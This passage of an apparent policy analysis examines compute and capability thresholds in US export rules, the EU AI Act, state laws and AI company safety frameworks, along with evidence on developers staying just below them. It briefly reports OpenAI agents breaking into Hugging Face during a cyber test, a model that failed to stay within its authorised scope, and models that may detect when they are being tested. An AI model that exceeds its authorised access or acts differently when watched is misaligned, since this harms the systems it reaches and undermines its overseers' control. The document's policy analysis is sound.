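Chinese companies could also avoid the limits by renting chips in other countries. Reuters reports that data centres grew rapidly in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could train and run models remotely. The export rules had mainly restricted the movement of chips, and a company that used them over the internet did not need to import any.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this with another numerical limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China or certain other countries with a total processing performance of more than 12 million. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access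 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also added licence requirements for chips sent to several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally withdrew a never-enforced worldwide licensing system from January 2025.

To prevent operators from dividing their capacity to stay below the 12 million threshold, BIS counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and balance work between them. But Morrison Foerster is already advising operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. On the firm's description of the rule, a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, as long as none of them had many other Chinese customers.

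The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator near the limit would have a reason to classify as much of its Chinese customers' work as possible under this exemption. Inspectors would find that classification harder to check than a chip's speed, because the same processors can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

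## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The American limit on rented computing is based on how fast a data centre can calculate. Thresholds in EU, California and New York law are instead based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, so these laws are closer to a capability trigger than the chip rules are, although none of them halts training.

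The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ai-act-law.eu). A model with these capabilities is classed as posing systemic risk. Its provider, normally the developer, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, collect information about serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The Commission can also decide that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so a provider that stays under the threshold may still have these duties.

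A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above that threshold at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first. The order therefore provides no evidence about how developers behave once a threshold binds them.

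California and New York have since brought the 10²⁶ figure back and added a test of revenue.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing brings | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident monitoring, security | In force |
| EU rule on modified models | One-third of the original training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for its changes | In force |
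| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same two tests | Similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These penalties are for breaking the rules, so a company that crosses the threshold and complies pays only for the extra work.

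That work probably costs much less than the training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems into line with the Act. Those estimates are not specific to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for which compliance may cost more. Training one of those models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

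### Aiming at 10²⁵

Developers can control training compute well enough to aim just below a threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two ways to estimate training compute, from the model or from the hardware.

The first usually multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of pieces of text in training, and then by six, since each parameter takes part in about six operations for each piece. Suppose a developer trains a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text:

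6 × (1.1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 1 percent below the EU threshold. The developer could have planned this before buying any computing time, by choosing how much text to train on.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 29 days at 40 percent of full speed would also perform about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 44 percent, they would perform 1.1 × 10²⁵. An error of four percentage points in estimating this share would therefore put the model on the other side of the threshold, much as two auditors disagreed about whether a French firm had reached 50 employees.

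Regulators also need to detect undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips. They also discuss a proposal that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to a run, before training starts. A regulator could then compare the planned figure with the final one, and a bunching study of so few companies would need that comparison.

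### Do models bunch below 10²⁵?

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it had estimated the training compute of 25 of them. The table groups those 25 into bins half an order of magnitude wide (a factor of about 3.2). It also separates models released before 1 August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, from those released later. ByteDance released versions of Doubao-pro both before and after that date, and the table counts it as later.

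| Training compute (FLOP) | Announced before August 2024 | Announced August 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | No full count | No full count |
| 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 3 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 | 5 |
| 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 1 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 0 | 1 |

Epoch looked for models above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its list does not systematically cover models below it, where any bunching would be. Epoch does name a few of those models, including Llama-3 70B at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴. It also counts 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

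Data from 2017 to 2023 give a rough idea of how many models to expect just below the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined how developers divided training compute among models of different sizes. Models ten times as large received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. Each of those models also used ten times as much, so the two groups must have contained about the same number of models. Without the Act, the bin just below 10²⁵ should therefore hold about as many models as the bin just above, which has 14.

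Even if all 22 of the uncertain models belonged in the lower bin, 22 against 14 would not be convincing evidence of bunching. The difference of 8 could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6.

Rapid growth in training runs could explain the fall from 11 to 3 in the bin just above the threshold, which might otherwise look like missing mass. Seven of the ten later models used more than 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with four of the earlier 15. Developers had also announced all 25 models before the duties began in August 2025, and one of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch made its list. At most, the table could show developers adjusting in advance.

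### Errors in the compute estimates

Many developers don't publish their training compute. When Epoch had too little information to calculate a model's compute directly, it estimated the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size could move 11 of the 14 models in the lowest counted bin below the threshold, although Epoch has firmer figures for four of them.

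From the test scores of the two models named above, Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for Llama-3 70B, putting both on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold. An estimate can also depend heavily on one assumption. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵, because it beat its predecessor on many tests and the predecessor had used that much.

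Estimating training compute from benchmark scores would also hide the developers that matter most to a bunching study. If a company stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below the 10²⁵ threshold, then made up the difference with better training techniques, its model would score well and the estimate would put it above the threshold.

Epoch's wider database has the same problem. According to Epoch AI, even records it labels "confident" are accurate only within a factor of three, which is almost the width of a bin in the table. The data therefore could not reveal a developer stopping at 99 percent of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kleven and Waseem could find a spike in Pakistan because they had far more cases and much narrower bins.

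### Who would stop short

Frontier developers had little reason to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the duties began. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. Cutting a training run's compute by 98 percent to avoid some evaluations and reports would make no commercial sense. Similarly, in the French model of firm size, only firms that would otherwise have been slightly above the size threshold stayed below it.

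The developers most likely to stay below the threshold are therefore smaller ones whose next model would slightly exceed it. At least one such company, the French developer Mistral, continued to scale up. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor with 2.1 × 10²⁵, though both came out before the Act entered into force.

Models can also end up below the threshold for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10²⁵ FLOP because they are small, and small models are cheaper to run. It judged some companies' image and video models to be below the threshold partly because the companies lacked the resources for a larger training run. American export limits have left Chinese developers with slower or fewer chips.

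A new model may not use more training compute than its predecessor, even when no threshold is near. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6 × 10²⁵. These estimates have wide margins, but both are more than three times the EU threshold, so the threshold can't explain why the later model didn't use more compute.

Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, may be the case that looks most like bunching, because it used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Meta also trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it wasn't avoiding the threshold as a general policy. Kumar and Manning also note that it is unclear whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover video generators.

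### How many models will cross

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations grew from one in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to more than 30 in June 2025. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

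Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assume that 40 percent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, and divide that training compute among models of different sizes using the older pattern.

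The forecast does not account for how developers respond to the law, so it could one day serve as the missing baseline for a bunching study. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their numbers would be too high if the rules made companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, as they might. But the forecast range is so wide that even a large response could go unnoticed. If 165 models would have crossed the threshold without the law and one in three stayed below because of it, the remaining 110 would still fall within the range.

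### Predicted ways of staying out of scope

Legal scholars expect companies to look for ways around the compute thresholds, but they have little evidence that companies are doing so. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They describe three kinds: keeping a product outside the AI Act altogether, fitting it into an exemption such as the one for scientific research, and placing it in a category with lighter duties.

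Yew and colleagues say that little such conduct has yet been documented under the Act, so they rely partly on precedents from other fields. Chrysler, for example, imported a 2001 vehicle as a passenger car to pay less tax, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four techniques that can make a model more capable while adding less to the official count of training compute than training a larger model would. They wrote before the US order was revoked, so some of their proposals refer to it.

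| Technique | Possible gap in the rules | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data | The US order did not say whether it counted | Count it when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Using an existing model to help train a new one | Unclear whether it counts if the first model was below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
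| Enlarging a model that is already trained | Not covered in the EU or US if the result also stays below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| More computing when the model answers | Neither rule counted it | Take it into account |

The 15 percent figure comes from an estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent as much compute as the original training. The EU's one-third threshold for modified models is more than twice as high, so a company could measurably improve another company's model without becoming a provider.

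A developer's use of these techniques would not prove that it was avoiding the law. Most frontier developers already fine-tune their models, and using a large model to train a smaller one saves money whatever the rules are. A regulator would need documents or witnesses to show why a developer chose a technique. BIS faced a similar problem with Nvidia's reduced chips. Pistillo and Villalobos would change what counts toward the threshold so that the developer's motive doesn't matter.

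Developers may not be able to avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model inside the company. Many of those duties depend on placing a product on the EU market, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it.

### Asking for a higher threshold

Companies can also ask the government to move the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for an increase from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that the lower threshold covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. The change would have made a large difference, since only two of the 25 models with estimates in Epoch's list were above 10²⁶.

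The submission also warns that a compute threshold could make models less safe, because companies might skip minor safety changes to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission was considering a rule that would add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train it. The submission's example is a model at 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which under that rule would pass the threshold after about half a percent more training, even if that training was meant to make it refuse dangerous requests.

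The one-third rule removes most of this problem for companies that modify other people's models. The problem may remain for the original developer, because the Act counts the cumulative compute used in training. A company lobbying against a rule has reason to describe its worst effects, but the incentive here follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the company's account.

France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and letting companies contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and as of July 2025 it planned to brief member states in September.

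The review was still one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi.

Lobbying makes bunching harder to interpret. A developer that expects the threshold to rise soon might delay a large model for a few months, which would look like deliberately staying below the threshold. Or it might cross the threshold anyway and expect its duties to lapse. Lobbying can also replace bunching, because successful lobbying frees a company from the duties without changing its models. Developers facing a halt would have much more to gain from a higher trigger, and would presumably lobby harder.

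### How well compute stands in for capability

The case for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute generally perform better. The relationship is strong enough for Epoch to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, but it can be loose, so some estimates are far off. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch's method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴.

Better algorithms further weaken the relationship between compute and capability over time. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every year. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover, even if no developer was trying to avoid it. At the same time, training runs keep growing, so the threshold also captures more models that are well behind the frontier. The industry submission objects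 to this over-inclusion, but also acknowledges that a compute threshold can miss large gains from relatively little compute.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at first tried to account for algorithmic progress. An early draft covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version replaced this test with a fixed number of operations. The earlier test would have kept pace with better algorithms, but a developer could not have known for certain from its own compute figures whether it was covered.

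Regulators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep rising. Developers would also find it harder to aim just below a relative threshold, because a rival's larger run could move it while their model was still in training. But the rule would release older models from oversight as developers trained larger ones, however dangerous the older models were.

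The EU threshold counts only training compute, but a model can often give better answers if it computes for longer before responding. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual efficient amount of compute at run time can typically replace about 99 percent of training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that run-time increases of 100,000 to a million times can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They caution that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such reductions.

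On the first estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used enough compute on each answer. That would be ruinously expensive for a service with millions of users, but more affordable for a developer running a few copies of the model for its own research. A halt triggered only by training compute would therefore leave that developer room to keep improving its models' capabilities.

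## AI companies and their own capability thresholds

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the existing rules most like a capability trigger. But each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides whether a model has crossed one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and theft before it releases a model at High. At Critical, it must also protect the model during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decides when this conditional halt ends.

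Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching these levels so that it can prepare safeguards before the model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans for each threshold from more demanding steps that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

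The table compares the three frameworks in the versions of April 2025 (OpenAI), September 2025 (Google DeepMind) and February 2026 (Anthropic).

| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, also for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No formal threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
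| Persuasion or manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Threshold, added in 2025 |
| Undermining human control | Studied, no threshold | Threshold for opportunities to commit serious sabotage | Exploratory |

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. The 2025 version left political manipulation to the company's rules for using its products, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. An OpenAI model could therefore become far more persuasive without reaching any threshold. This would allow OpenAI to steer development toward persuasion, but dropping the threshold is not evidence that it then put more work into it.

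### OpenAI's cyber levels

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

OpenAI first applied the High safeguards for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. It did so as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's tests and safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach Critical. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

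On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI restricted what most customers could do with Astra rather than trying to weaken the model until it could classify it as High, so the full capability still exists inside the company. Nvidia's reduced chips complied with export rules in a similar way, because those rules covered what Nvidia shipped and not what it could make.

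The pause in August is weak evidence about how OpenAI responds to a threshold, because the company had another reason to slow down. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It classified Astra as Critical four days later, so the designation does not appear to have caused the pause.

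OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model can have this behavioural problem at any level of capability, so this is not a case of stopping short of a threshold. According to *AI #196*, from the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

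### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how fast its models are improving. According to Zinner, the policy allows two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and Anthropic said in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. Several conditions apply to the doubling:

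- Anthropic must observe it or expect it.
- Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

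Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough. A researcher who runs ten experiments in the time it used to take to run one may still have to wait for the same training run, or find that none of the ten ideas works.

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed several times between August and November 2026. The table's sources are Zinner, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and, for Opus 5.5's speed, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

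| Date | Document | Pace compared with baseline | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Less than 2 | No |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2 | "Plausible" that the pace exceeded 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | No |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | |
| 2 November | Prospectus for investors | | "May imminently" be met |
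| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | | Not by this model, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Revised prospectus | | Yes, based on expectations |

The last two entries are compatible because Anthropic was judging a single model on 9 November and the likely course of its research on 10 November. It told investors that it based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

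### What METR measured

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) five days before the revised prospectus. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

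Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise after October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, as if scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that the estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

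The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

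Based on interviews and internal records, most of METR's team also concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much weight this conclusion deserves.

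METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold both compare rates of progress, but they use different baselines. In a German translation of the assessment on uncutnews.ch, METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with its fastest extended progress without AI help. If the best such period in the earlier example had brought 12 points a year, a rise of 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.6.

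The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain. In the example, AI would explain about 7 of the 9 extra points a year, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. This would not put Anthropic below the threshold, because automation has to explain only a substantial part of the doubling.

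Two other figures from Anthropic measure different things, though they may look comparable. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. Claude led 26 percent of that work in August, but a model could lead a quarter of the research without doubling the rate of progress.

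METR's assessment therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that Anthropic had reached the threshold by October. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying in a statement quoted by thezvi that her reading of the assessment and the policy suggested Anthropic had already crossed it. Results near any capability threshold also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities and on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

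### An estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's August risk report is the best candidate for a case in which a company judged itself just below a threshold. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

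Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, almost as close as Nvidia's H20 chip was to its performance limit. But Nvidia could set the speed of its chip, whereas Anthropic was estimating something it could barely measure. METR's later analysis put the uncertainty at 1.5 to 2.8 or wider, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether the true figure was above or below 2, and even weaker evidence of whether Anthropic was aiming to stay below.

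METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic also thought this was possible, but left that view out of the public version. Similarly, some French employers publicly declared 49 workers when more detailed records pointed to a different figure. Those records clearly showed 50 or more workers, however, whereas METR found only that a crossing was plausible.

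There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic was deliberately hiding that its models had crossed a threshold. Brinsa reports that the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

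METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

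The reviews suggest a weakness in how Anthropic presents evidence near its thresholds, but they also exist because Anthropic let an outside group examine private data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had begun the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. His statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that full disclosure would show other developers how to go faster. This explanation is plausible, and the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially.

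Anthropic then declared the threshold met without waiting for an observed doubling. This is hard to reconcile with a company determined to stay officially below 2. But it did so in a prospectus, days before its shares were due to start trading. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives the trading date as 19 November. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose a possible crossing in the prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

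The prospectus also contains an innocent explanation for the changing statements. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. A developer that measures progress from finished models will tend to judge itself to be below a threshold for a while after crossing it, even if it reports honestly.

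### Changing what a threshold does

A company that controls its own framework can also move a threshold or weaken the consequences of crossing it. Anthropic did the latter in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

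Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. Its old pledge would have required it to stop if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to watch for threats from staff and from models, strengthen security, and test models more systematically for misalignment. In the November prospectus, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

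OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The adjustment wouldn't change the capability level that triggers the requirements, but it could make them easier to meet.

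On a charitable reading, these changes correct a mistake in the original pledges, because a developer that pauses while its rivals continue may only hand the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic's new policy also put more emphasis on published safety goals and risk reports open to outside review. METR's criticisms in May and November came from reviewing those reports, so the policy that removed the halt also added scrutiny.

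Some of the new commitments have produced results. Anthropic planned to build a method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The comparison covered safeguards against biological weapons. The method was one of the measures attached to the research threshold, so at least part of the preparation was in place when Anthropic declared the threshold met five weeks later.

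Critics see the same changes as proof that companies abandon voluntary halts when halting might hurt them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the new Anthropic policy *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The timing supports this view, since progress was accelerating and competition was intense. But the February change by itself does not show that Anthropic expected to cross the research threshold within the year, because the company could have wanted more freedom regardless of its forecasts.

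Precautionary designations are better evidence of good faith, because the company accepts restrictions before it has to. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for proof, and Anthropic counted expected acceleration towards its threshold. Even so, the commercial cost is uncertain, because a Critical rating restricts sales of a model's cyber features but is also a sign to customers that the model is exceptionally capable. OpenAI was advertising Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity.

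### No slowdown before the threshold

British firms began to grow more slowly about £22,000 below the VAT threshold. Anthropic shows no comparable slowdown. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, when it was near or past its research threshold. METR found that progress had accelerated over the preceding year.

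Anthropic slowed down afterwards. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and had barred new frontier models from helping develop their successors for 14 days. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

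Anthropic said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay, and the account of Amodei's essay does not link the delay to the research threshold. If the threshold did contribute, Anthropic slowed down after crossing it rather than stopping short of it. The company also chose the delay and could end it on its own.

Companies had little reason to bunch below their own thresholds, because crossing one led only to extra safeguards, restricted features or a delay of weeks, and the company decided how long any pause would last. OpenAI's Critical level came closest to a real halt, yet OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached it. Crossing would hurt a developer much more if it triggered a mandatory halt, so the developer would also gain far more from the same uncertainty that let Anthropic describe 1.97 as "not yet" 2.

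## OpenAI's proposed ceiling on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits for all frontier developers, in place of thresholds that each company writes for itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

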